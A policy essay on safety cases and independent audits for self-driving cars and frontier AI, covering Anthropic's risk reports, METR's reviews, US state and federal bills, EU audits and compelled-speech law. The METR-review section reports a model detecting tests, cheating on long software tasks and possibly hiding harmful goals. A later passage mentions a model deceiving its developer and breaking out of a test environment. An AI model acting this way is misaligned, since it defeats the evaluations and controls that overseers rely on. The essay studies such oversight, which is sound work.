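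Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each way a part could malfunction by how badly someone could be hurt, how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter, and how easily the driver could stay in control. Worse ratings mean stricter design and testing requirements. A fault that could jerk the steering at highway speed would get the strictest requirements. The procedure suits driverless cars less well, because they have no driver to regain control. They can also crash with nothing broken, for example by mistaking a cyclist for a road sign. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers that kind of failure, and *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes avoiding unreasonable risk as central to both standards.

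UL 4600, an American standard for self-driving vehicles, requires a safety case. It gives developers long lists of hazards and common mistakes to address but does not set an acceptable level of risk. The developer must state that level, and an independent assessor checks whether the argument supports it.

Suppose a company wants to run driverless taxis in one city. Its safety case might contain:

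- a top claim, that the taxis pose no unreasonable risk on that city's streets in dry weather at up to 45 miles an hour;
- a definition of "unreasonable", for instance that the taxis must injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the same streets;
- sub-claims that the car copes with broken parts, that it drives safely when nothing is broken, and that staff maintain the fleet and respond to emergencies;
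- evidence for each sub-claim, such as failure rates, simulations, track tests and supervised driving;
- assumptions, such as that simulated pedestrians behave like real ones;
- known doubts, such as how little the taxis have driven near schools.

A critic can attack a structured safety argument one part at a time, which isn't possible when an officer simply signs a certification without giving reasons. For example, if a self-driving car is tested in simulations where children never run into the road, the evidence that it drives safely is weaker, and anyone can see that the argument's top claim is weaker too.

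The definition of "unreasonable" is the hardest part to defend. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025), a UN regulation and an EU regulation both treat safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and use human driving as the baseline, but neither makes clear how to handle harms that accident statistics miss. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* argues that being safer than human drivers overall is not enough. For example, a fleet that halved road deaths might still kill more pedestrians than before.

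Developers of automated cars can at least correct their estimates. Waymo approves a driving system after a readiness review, then monitors whether the cars meet the measures used to approve it. Crashes are common enough to show whether the safety argument was right, but only after a fleet has driven a very long way.

### The SELF DRIVE Act

Congress is considering whether to require safety cases for automated vehicles. According to BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, the U.S. Congress' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) would require an argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicles do not pose an unreasonable risk of accidents, death or injury. A manufacturer would need a safety case for every version of its driving system before selling it, according to PolicyRisk's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*. The detailed rule would be due by September 30, 2027. The bill was still in committee in May 2026,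 and *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (Bilirakis, 2026) proposed replacing its entire text.

Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* explains that manufacturers would have to make their safety cases available to regulators. But at a hearing on an earlier draft, Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected that nothing required companies to submit them routinely, Smart Cities Dive reported. In written testimony, Brooks (2026) warned that companies could put vehicles on the road without "even minimal safety evaluation by federal authorities". A safety case that no outsider has to read gives the public little more than a certificate would, though it does leave a record that investigators can examine after a crash.

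### Arguments that a model is safe enough

The simplest argument that an AI model is safe is that it lacks the ability to cause the harm. A company making this argument doesn't need to know who will use the model or why. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that companies could defend current models by spelling out the arguments already implicit in their safety frameworks, but would need other arguments as models became more dangerous.

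A company might argue that its safeguards prevent misuse. Anthropic, for example, uses filters that screen conversations about biological weapons, and pays outsiders to look for ways around them. A company might also argue that it has limited the possible damage by restricting who gets the model, perhaps by offering a biology model only to a few vetted laboratories. Or it might argue that the model would not use its abilities to cause harm, which requires ruling out hidden objectives.

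*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), from GovAI and Britain's AI Safety Institute, sets out how to argue that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities. The developer lists the ways a model could contribute to a serious attack, chooses test tasks to represent them, specifies the test conditions and reports the results. The reasoning is that a model that could shut down a power grid could surely break into a simple practice network, so one that fails to break in, even with good tools and skilled testers, cannot shut down the grid.

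This argument works only if the practice task is easier than the real attack and the model was trying. If the model succeeds at the practice task, the argument no longer shows whether the model could attack the grid, which may still be much too hard for it.

### Anthropic's argument about automated research

That problem affected the February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). The company rated the risk of sabotage by its models as "very low but not negligible", and gave the same rating to the risk of their helping with known chemical and biological weapons. It rated the risk from new chemical and biological weapons as low, but with substantial uncertainty.

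Its rating for automated research was "very low". The fear is that a model able to do most scientific research by itself could upset the balance of power between countries, or speed up AI development so much that people lost control of it. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, could not do this:

| Step in the argument | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| The risk is very low unless a model can fully automate research in an important field. | Judgment |
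| AI research gives early warning, so a model that cannot automate it is unlikely to automate the other fields. | Judgment |
| A model that cannot replace an entry-level researcher cannot automate AI research. | Judgment |
| Opus 4.6 cannot replace an entry-level researcher. | Tests and a staff survey |
| Progress has not sped up sharply. | Measurements, in which Anthropic had low confidence |
| The risk of catastrophe is therefore very low. | Judgment |

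The tests could no longer rule out entry-level ability in Opus 4.6. The model solved about 21 of 45 hard software problems, but it came close to the top score on most tasks in one set of research exercises. On another set it scored 0.613, and Anthropic had meant to rule out entry-level ability only for scores below 0.6. The designer of the exercises had chosen that cutoff by judgment.

The remaining evidence was a survey in which Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff whether Opus 4.6, with better tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none thought the model met the threshold. So the one step in the argument that seemed to depend on testing also depended mostly on opinion.

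### What the outside reviewers found

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence in Anthropic's report "inadequate to establish this". With only that evidence, they would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

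Several of their objections concerned the survey. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so the result would have been the same if all 16 people had privately put the chance at 40 percent. Anthropic followed up only with the five people who had first given more worrying answers. One of the five never directly answered the question, so the report was wrong to count that person as a no. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

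METR also questioned steps that no survey could support. Anthropic had offered no argument that AI research would be automated before weapons research. Ruling out full automation also does not rule out the danger, because a model might speed up AI research dangerously while people still directed it. METR was persuaded partly by its own tests and partly because months of public use had produced no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating any dangerous field.

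The section on automated research had no marked redactions, though it relied on internal evidence that the public could not see. Anthropic's separate report on sabotage had five redactions, which the company said were to protect intellectual property in four cases and public safety in one. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) judged that publishing the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, although Anthropic could have released part of one with little downside.

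In that review, METR again accepted the top claim, that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but disputed the support for it. Anthropic had tested whether the model had harmful goals, but METR suspected that the model could often detect that it was being tested. METR also had examples of bad behavior that those tests had missed. On one set of long software tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10 percent of METR's runs. METR marked itself "uncertain" about whether the model was incapable of hiding harmful goals. It also objected that the main evidence for the limits of the model's abilities was the same survey of 16 people.

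Newer models have made it harder to argue that a model is safe because it is unable to cause harm. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities, though it still thought the model probably could not reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. In September, METR (2026) was uncertain about Claude Mythos 5.2 but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

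Redactions have also become more of a problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on far more internal information, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other AI developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers could not check how it had reached them. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings, and even researchers at both organizations who saw everything were unsure how to put it together.

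*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of how much a published version can leave out. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The private version gave a best estimate of just under twice as fast, and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher than that. Both versions could be accurate, but readers of the public one could not tell how close the estimate was to a doubling.

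### The Nimrod safety case

Someone who sets out to prove that a system is safe may collect only supporting evidence. The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. In September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, probably because fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft's safety case had taken nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the official inquiry printed in the London Review of Books.

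Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes his finding that those involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. But Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* recounts that the design flaws behind the fire dated from 1969, 1979 and 1989, and that earlier incidents should have served as a warning. In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) blamed a culture of "paper safety", whose symptoms included obscure language, excessive length and audits that looked only at process. He had recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", so that authors would start by looking for danger.

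Haddon-Cave found that a competent safety case would have identified the Nimrod's fire risk and prevented the accident. The people who wrote the actual safety case had treated it as paperwork. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* contrasts their approach with that of Lord Cullen, who led an inquiry into a rail disaster and held that a safety case should help people think about risk.

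Anthropic's survey had a milder form of the same weakness, since the company asked only the worried employees to think again. METR's use of a clean public record also resembles the "safe anyway" argument, but the strength of that evidence depends on the claim. If Opus 4.6 could run a research program by itself, some of its many users would probably have reported it. Months without such reports are decent evidence that it can't. They are much weaker evidence against a hidden goal that the model would act on only rarely, just as 30 years of flying was weak evidence against a rare fire.

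### Harms missing from the list

A safety case can cover only the harms its writers thought to include. When a blackout in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals, some Waymo cars stopped and blocked the streets. A safety case about collisions could be entirely correct and still omit the risk of an ambulance getting stuck behind a stopped taxi.

Anthropic's February report covered sabotage, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. It left out nuclear and radiological weapons, reasoning that access to materials limits their development more than knowledge does. The company also used "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and dealt with legal definitions, such as the one in California's SB 53, in separate documents. An officer who had to certify that a model posed no unreasonable risk of any harm named in a statute could not rely on that report alone.

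One remedy is to claim explicitly that the list of dangers is complete. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) did this in its argument about misalignment, the danger that a model acts on goals its developers did not intend. One of its eight main claims is "Threat modeling is sufficient". A reviewer can dispute that claim by naming a danger the company left out. But there can hardly be stronger evidence for it than that capable people looked for other dangers and found none.

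UL 4600 deals with the problem by giving developers a list that others compiled from past failures. An AI company could use a similar list for hacking, where there are now real incidents to draw on. For loss of control, the list would consist largely of conjectures, and experts who think the danger is imaginary would object to including them.

### Doubts, reviewers and updates

Engineers have three main defenses against a one-sided safety case. They can require its authors to list their doubts, bring in someone to attack the argument, and revise the case when something goes wrong.

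In the limitations section of its August report, Anthropic acknowledges that its models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes and might recognize tests more often. This helps an honest reader and makes it harder for an officer to claim later that nobody knew. But a list of doubts does not show how much they should count, so one expert could read them as routine caution while another could think they undermine the whole argument. METR has suggested that Anthropic go further and predict which long tasks a model cannot do, so that the model's success at one of them would prove the company wrong.

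Adversarial review has improved the reports. After METR criticized a draft of the sabotage report, Anthropic revised it, and METR withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. How much a reviewer can find depends on access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it made no redactions. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

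When a harm is disputed, the choice of reviewer may decide the result. METR and Anthropic share many assumptions about which AI dangers matter. A competent reviewer could have thought automated research was harmless and asked why the report covered it, or worried mainly about emotional dependence on chatbots and asked why the report left that out.

Updating works when failures come to light. In August, Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company had introduced those filters in May 2025, so the gap almost certainly included February 2026, when the earlier report listed them as a protection. The discovery showed that an assumption in a published safety argument had been false for months without anyone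 correcting it, though it did not show that anyone had misused a model. Anthropic could find the error because a filter is either on or off. A company that wrongly dismissed a remote chance of catastrophe would have no comparable way to find its error unless the catastrophe happened.

In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". METR could agree or disagree with such a rating, but neither term has a fixed probability. Two organizations could both endorse "very low" even though one might take it to mean one in a thousand and the other one in a million.

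People who agreed on the probability of harm could still disagree about whether the risk was reasonable. In February, Anthropic concluded that its work to date passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because the work kept the company in a position to do things that might benefit the public. Someone who thought other companies would do those things just as well could accept all four of Anthropic's risk ratings and still call the risk unreasonable.

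## What an independent auditor can confirm

A law can require an independent auditor to examine a company's claims, as SB 1047 would have done from 2026. Accountants already give opinions on many things besides money, such as computer security or customer satisfaction. Their professional rules set out when they may give an opinion and when they must decline the work.

### The rule about suitable criteria

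The main international rules for this work are in the IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board. An auditor may accept a job only if there are suitable criteria, meaning benchmarks for judging the subject. For company accounts, the criteria are the accounting rules. Suitable criteria have five qualities:

- relevance: the results help the intended readers make decisions;
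- completeness: the criteria do not leave out factors that could change those decisions;
- reliability: different auditors who apply the criteria in similar circumstances get reasonably consistent results;
- neutrality: the results are free from bias;
- understandability: the intended readers can understand the results.

If the criteria are unsuitable and nobody can fix them, the auditor must refuse the job unless a law requires it. If a law does require it, the auditor's report must not claim to follow the standard. An auditor who discovers the problem partway through must consider withdrawing. An auditor who stays must give a qualified or negative opinion, or decline to give an opinion.

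*AT Section 101*, an older American standard from the accountants' professional institute (AICPA), listed four qualities instead of five but had the same rule. Accountants were not to take on work if the criteria were "so subjective or vague" that competent people could not ordinarily get consistent measurements. Its replacement took effect in May 2017, and the main parts of the new standard are based on ISAE 3000, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

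The rule allows auditors to reach different answers. The AICPA accepted that auditors often must use considerable judgment, and that reasonable estimates vary more for a forecast than for last year's investment returns. It also accepted that one subject can have several suitable sets of criteria. One company might measure customer satisfaction by whether it resolved every complaint, and another by how many customers bought again within three months. A company could do well on one measure and badly on the other, so an auditor's opinion means little to a reader who doesn't know which criteria were used.

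### Reasonable and limited assurance

Auditors offer two levels of assurance, reasonable and limited. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low and states an opinion, such as "the company complied in all material respects". (An early draft of SB 1047 used "reasonable assurance" for a developer's own confidence in its model.) For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk of being wrong, and reports only whether it found anything that suggested a material error.

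Under the IAASB's rules, a subject that is unfit for reasonable assurance is unfit for limited assurance too. An auditor who can't confirm that a model poses no unreasonable risk therefore can't fall back on writing that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that it does. An auditor also may not switch to limited assurance partway through because the evidence has turned out to be too thin. Limited assurance involves less checking than reasonable assurance, but the auditor still has to know what evidence of an unreasonable risk would look like in order to notice it.

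### Auditing "the developer followed its framework"

Suppose an AI company's safety framework contains three commitments. Before releasing any new model, the company will test whether it can help with biological weapons. It will also require two managers to approve every copy of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and it will apply safeguards "appropriate to the risk".

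An auditor can check the first commitment by comparing the test logs with the release dates. The second may involve too many records to read. If staff copied the weights 4,000 times in a year, the auditor could pick 60 of those copies at random and check that each has two signatures. If they all do, the 3/n formula gives 95 percent confidence that fewer than 5 percent of the year's copies lacked approval. The formula is more trustworthy here than in tests of a model because the auditor can sample fairly from a list of past copies, while no such list exists of what users will ask a model in the future. The auditor still has to check that the list is complete, because someone who stole the weights would probably not have recorded the copy.

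The third commitment is much harder to audit. An auditor can find out whether the company recorded a reason for choosing its safeguards, but two auditors could easily disagree about whether the safeguards were appropriate. Auditors can check whether a company followed its framework only to the extent that the framework is specific, so a company that expects an audit has a reason to keep its promises vague.

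An AI company that writes its own audit criteria has a reason to keep them modest, so they may be neither neutral nor complete. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board tells auditors to consider who chose the criteria, and says an audit is more likely to have a rational purpose if the intended readers helped choose them. Criteria designed for a single audit are unsuitable if the result would mislead those readers. A newspaper reader who sees that an AI company "passed its safety audit" will probably not realize that the company wrote the criteria.

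### Auditing "the model poses no unreasonable risk"

The two statements fare differently on the five qualities:

| | "The developer followed its framework" | "The model poses no unreasonable risk" |
|---|---|---|
| **Relevance** | Moderate, since a weak framework tells readers little about danger | High, since this is what people want to know |
| **Completeness** | Limited to the harms the developer listed | Nobody can list every serious harm |
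| **Reliability** | Good for specific commitments, poor for vague ones | Poor, since qualified people disagree about the same tests |
| **Neutrality** | Doubtful if the developer wrote the framework | Depends on who decides how much risk is too much |
| **Understandability** | Good if readers can see the framework | Poor, since readers will assume different levels of risk |

The public would rather have the statement about risk, but it fails on reliability, which is reason enough for an auditor to refuse the job.

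Auditors presume that criteria set by law are suitable unless something indicates otherwise. A legislature could write "no unreasonable risk" into a statute, and an auditor would then start from that presumption. But when qualified experts read the same test results and reach opposite conclusions, their disagreement is strong evidence that the criterion is unsuitable. Under the standard, vague descriptions of expectations are also not suitable criteria. The presumption would be much easier to defend for a law that named a test and a passing score than for one that named only a general duty.

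Auditors already approve estimates, such as a bank's future loan losses, but they can check those against accounting rules and years of actual defaults. The outbreak forecasters described earlier disagreed so widely that an AI company's officer could have chosen any figure within their range, and an auditor would have had no grounds for calling it wrong.

Auditors may also rely on a specialist, after checking the specialist's competence, objectivity and methods. This works well when an accountant needs a geologist to estimate the size of an oil field. When specialists disagree, though, the auditor's choice of specialist largely determines the conclusion.

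When only part of a subject has suitable criteria, the IAASB allows an auditor to audit that part alone. An auditor could confirm that a company ran its biological tests and reported them accurately, if the auditor's report made clear that it did not cover the model's overall risk.

### The EU's audits of "systemic risk"

The European Union has tried using auditors to examine loosely defined harms. Its Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year and take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against those risks. The Act lists broad areas to consider, including illegal content, fundamental rights, elections, public health, children and mental well-being. It does not define systemic risk or state how much is acceptable.

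The company must also pay for an annual independent audit. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments or negative. The European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, requires reasonable assurance for these audits, so in principle an auditor must be highly confident that a platform handled its risks properly.

The companies published the first round of reports in late 2024. Auditors had to decide what the Act meant by words such as "diligently", which it leaves undefined. The Commission's audit rules require each platform to give its auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. Some auditors adopted the platform's definitions of unclear terms and disclosed this. Auditors may withhold a conclusion if they explain why. Some did so for duties that the Commission was already investigating, which left the public without an audit opinion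 on some of the most contested questions.

Using the platform's own definitions makes the audit possible, but the auditor then checks only whether the platform met its own standards. If a platform decides that it has assessed a risk diligently once three departments have reviewed it, an auditor can confirm that the three reviews took place, but this doesn't show whether teenagers are any safer. A platform with lower standards would find it easier to get a positive opinion.

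The practice is easier to defend as a first step. Once an auditor has published a platform's definition, researchers can criticize it and the Commission can insist on a better one the following year. Accounting rules developed in a similar way, through long arguments about particular cases. The Commission can also investigate a platform whatever its auditor concluded. But it has found specific duties easier to enforce. Its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading verification badges, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers who wanted public data, and the Commission did not have to measure a systemic risk to establish any of them.

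### Illinois and the audit of compliance

Illinois has the first American law that requires large AI developers to undergo independent audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on July 7, 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). From January 1, 2028, a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an auditor every year to assess whether it has substantially complied with the law. Compliance includes publishing a safety framework and following it.

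The auditor must describe any material departure from the rules and the reason for it. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the developer has given senior staff the power to carry out the framework. The lead auditor signs to certify the results. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents. To protect its secrets, the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. An auditor who can't take notes will find it hard to keep records that would let a second auditor check the work.

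The Illinois auditor mostly has to judge conduct, and the criteria should be suitable where the law or the framework is specific. But some of the definitions still require difficult judgments. For example, developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts as one only if this demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. An auditor who found an unreported breakout from a test environment would have to decide whether it demonstrated such a risk. That question is close to the dispute over how to interpret the Hugging Face attack.

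California's SB 53 has a similar gap. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026), a page introducing a new bill, calls it unclear whether the Hugging Face attack met the law's reporting threshold. If a legislator's office can't tell, an auditor would struggle to determine whether a company that didn't report such an attack had broken the law.

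It is also unclear who will do the audits. Latham & Watkins warns that accounting firms may not know enough about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence the law requires.

### The FRONTIER Act and the judgment of adequacy

The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act, the bill in Congress, has two layers of checking. The first is an annual audit, much like the one in Illinois, of whether a developer has followed its own framework. It would apply to developers that have taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years.

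The second layer covers developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. They would also have to hire a licensed verification organization to judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough for the model's benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company that followed its framework perfectly could still fail this assessment if the framework was weak.

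The U.S. House of Representatives text partly addresses the shortage of criteria. To get a license, a verifier would submit a plan listing the benchmarks, metrics and methods it intends to use, and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to find every element adequate. The criteria would therefore be approved before anyone applied them to a model. But each verifier would write its own plan, so two verifiers could follow their plans exactly and still reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and the developer would choose which one to hire. Minimum requirements from the Under Secretary might narrow the differences.

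The bill would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate a verifier's findings. This could also show how reliable the criteria are, though that may not be the provision's main purpose. If a second verifier examined the same model without knowing the first one's conclusion, agreement between them would be some evidence that the criteria were reliable, while repeated disagreement would show that they were not, even if each verifier had worked carefully.

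The verifier's lead official would have to certify that each report was accurate and complete. The official would also have to sign a separate opinion on whether the developer's planned response was adequate, within seven days of hearing it. This comes close to a signed judgment about the model's risk. Because the bill calls it a "professional judgment", a court would probably treat it as an opinion and ask whether the official believed it and had a proper basis for it.

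A verifier could lose its license if models it had verified fell short, or if its methods had become obsolete. It could keep the license if the developer had ignored its advice, so a nervous verifier might recommend every fix it can think of. The threat of losing the license may also be weaker than it sounds, because the government would have to show that the model's risks outweighed its benefits, unless a catastrophe had already made that clear. The verifier could bring its own experts to argue the opposite.

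The bill would make it hard for injured people to sue a licensed verifier over a catastrophe. They would need clear and convincing evidence that the verifier had caused death or serious injury through willful misconduct. Without some protection, few organizations might take the job, since a single catastrophe could bankrupt them. But under this rule, a careless verifier would risk little more than losing its license.

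### California's plan to assign the evaluators

California adopted laws in September 2026 that set up a framework for independent verification organizations and a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* (2026) reported that the governor's office described them as the country's first standards for outside AI audits. A registry can help a company find an auditor but gives the auditor no standard for how much risk is too much. In October 2026, Johnson reported in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that lawmakers were still learning about the pitfalls of mandatory AI audits.

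Bauer-Kahan's ASSURE Act, introduced on December 7, 2026, would have the state assign evaluators to work inside every frontier developer that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. Developers would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally and before releasing it. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the state's Office of Emergency Services could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release.

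In *RTFB*, a commentary on the bill, Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes it as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and real enforcement. He strongly endorses it but expects that its technical problems will need fixing. The bill is only a proposal, and Newsweek notes that a federal draft would override state laws on AI development for three years.

If the evaluators were assigned, the developer could not shop around for a lenient one. An evaluator embedded in the company could also ask about a worrying test result on the day it arrives, whereas an annual auditor reads about decisions months later. But evaluators who share an office with the staff they are checking may come to see things the staff's way. Auditors call this the familiarity threat, and the ethics code that ISAE 3000 relies on lists it alongside self-interest and intimidation.

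### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two companies have given outsiders access without waiting for a law to require it. One of them, Anthropic, announced on October 15, 2026 that it had given six METR staff access like that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

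OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

These arrangements give the assessors far more access than outsiders usually get, but they differ from an audit. The company chose the assessors, whereas a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners. The assessors also have no common criteria. They investigate what seems important and report what they think, which may be more useful than a formal opinion while the subject is so unsettled. But readers can't compare a reassuring report on one company with a worrying report on another, because the assessors may have looked at different things and used different standards.

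The limits on publication matter most when the conclusion depends on judgment. A reader loses little by not seeing the logs behind a finding that a filter was off for a month. But when an assessor concludes that a risk is low, the reader needs the reasons, which the company often wants to redact. That happened with METR's October report on how fast AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

### Independence, access and the missing criteria

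The schemes differ most in who chooses the assessor and what the assessor has to judge:

| Scheme | Who chooses the assessor | What the assessor judges | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Digital Services Act** | Platform | Compliance, including the handling of systemic risks | In force |
| **Illinois SB 315** | Developer | Substantial compliance with the law | Law; audits start in 2028 |
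| **FRONTIER Act, compliance audit** | Developer | Whether the developer followed its framework | Bill |
| **FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier** | Developer, from licensed organizations | Whether safeguards are adequate | Bill |
| **ASSURE Act** | State | Oversight from inside the company | Bill |
| **Anthropic and OpenAI** | Company | Matters within the agreed scope | Under way |

Legislators can make an auditor more independent by banning financial ties, having the state assign the auditor, or paying for the work from a levy on the whole industry. Strict rules would shrink an already small pool of qualified auditors, because the people who understand frontier models best have often worked for the companies that build them or hope to. But other industries have dealt with versions of this problem.

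Auditors' access to AI companies is improving quickly. Much of the criticism of AI evaluation has been that outsiders see too little, and a law can require companies to open their files. Those files may be nearly all an auditor needs to check claims about a company's conduct.

More access helps less in checking a claim about a model's risk. Some of the researchers who saw all the evidence behind METR's October report were still unsure what it showed overall. The problem was the lack of an agreed way to draw a conclusion from the evidence, rather than missing documents or dishonesty. An auditor in their position would have had to decline to give an opinion.

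Whoever writes the audit criteria makes a value judgment about which risks are unreasonable. If the developer writes them, the audit checks the company against its own standards. If each verifier writes its own, the result may depend on which verifier the developer hires. A regulator has the best claim to decide on the public's behalf, but it would have to choose tests and thresholds that many experts would reject, and revise them every few months as the models changed. It could start where auditors already agree, and find those areas by sending two teams to the same company and comparing their reports.

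## Whether a government may compel a statement about a disputed harm

Even if a regulator chose the tests and thresholds, a law that makes a company state how risky its model is could be unconstitutional. The First Amendment to the US Constitution gives companies, as well as people, a right not to speak. A developer could therefore refuse to sign a certificate and argue that the state has no right to demand one. It could also argue that "unreasonable risk" is too vague a standard to punish anyone for violating.

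### Facts, opinions and levels of review

Governments make businesses disclose many things, from the ingredients in a cereal to the interest rate on a loan. The leading case on these rules is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised for clients injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. He promised they would owe no legal fees if they lost, but did not mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to say so. People value advertisements for the information in them, so an advertiser has little constitutional interest in withholding a fact.

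Courts now review compelled statements at three levels:

- If a business must disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its product or service, the rule only has to be reasonably related to a substantial public interest and not unduly burdensome. The government usually wins.
- Other compelled commercial speech must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
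- Compelled speech that is not commercial usually gets strict scrutiny. The government must show a compelling interest and a rule narrowly tailored to it, and it usually loses.

If a scientific dispute makes a compelled statement controversial, the lenient test no longer applies. The dispute can therefore weaken a disclosure law before a court has considered how serious the danger is.

The Supreme Court has never defined "uncontroversial". In 2018 it refused to apply the lenient test to a California law that made clinics opposed to abortion post a notice about state-funded services, including abortion. It said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings. Much of the law on disputed science comes from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, including California.

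### Mobile phones and weedkiller

In 2015 the city of Berkeley required shops to give mobile phone buyers a notice stating that federal guidelines limit exposure to radio-frequency radiation, that carrying a phone in a pocket or bra might lead to exposure above those limits, and that the manual explained safe use. CTIA, a trade association, objected that nobody had proved the radiation dangerous.

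The Ninth Circuit upheld the notice in *CTIA v. Berkeley* (2019). It agreed that the record contained no proof of danger but called this "beside the point". Federal regulators had known there was no proof when they set the exposure limit as a precaution, about 50 times below the level at which laboratory animals showed harm. The court examined the notice sentence by sentence and found each one true. Judge Michelle Friedland, dissenting in part, thought that the sentences together gave the misleading message that phones were unsafe.

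Four years later the same court rejected a warning about glyphosate, the main active ingredient in the weedkiller Roundup. California's Proposition 65 requires businesses to warn people about chemicals on the state's list of carcinogens. Glyphosate went on the list because the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) had classified it as "probably carcinogenic". The EPA, California's own health hazard office and regulators in Europe, Canada and Japan had all concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer. They disagreed partly because IARC assesses whether a substance can cause cancer at some dose, not how likely it is to do so at the doses people receive.

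California proposed several wordings for its glyphosate cancer warning. The last one reported IARC's classification, the EPA's opposite conclusion, and that other authorities had reached conclusions similar to the EPA's. In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), the Ninth Circuit rejected it by two votes to one. The court held that even if each sentence was true, the warning elevated "one side of a legitimately unresolved scientific debate". The warning also failed intermediate scrutiny, partly because California could publish its view on its own website without making sellers repeat it.

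Both cases involved an unproven danger, but Berkeley's notice restated a federal guideline that undisputedly existed, while California wanted sellers to repeat a scientific finding that most regulators rejected. California's warning could have failed even if the finding hadn't been a minority view. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit had affirmed an order blocking a cancer warning for acrylamide, a chemical found in some foods, when reputable bodies were more evenly divided. Experts on AI risk are also divided, so that precedent would be useful to a developer.

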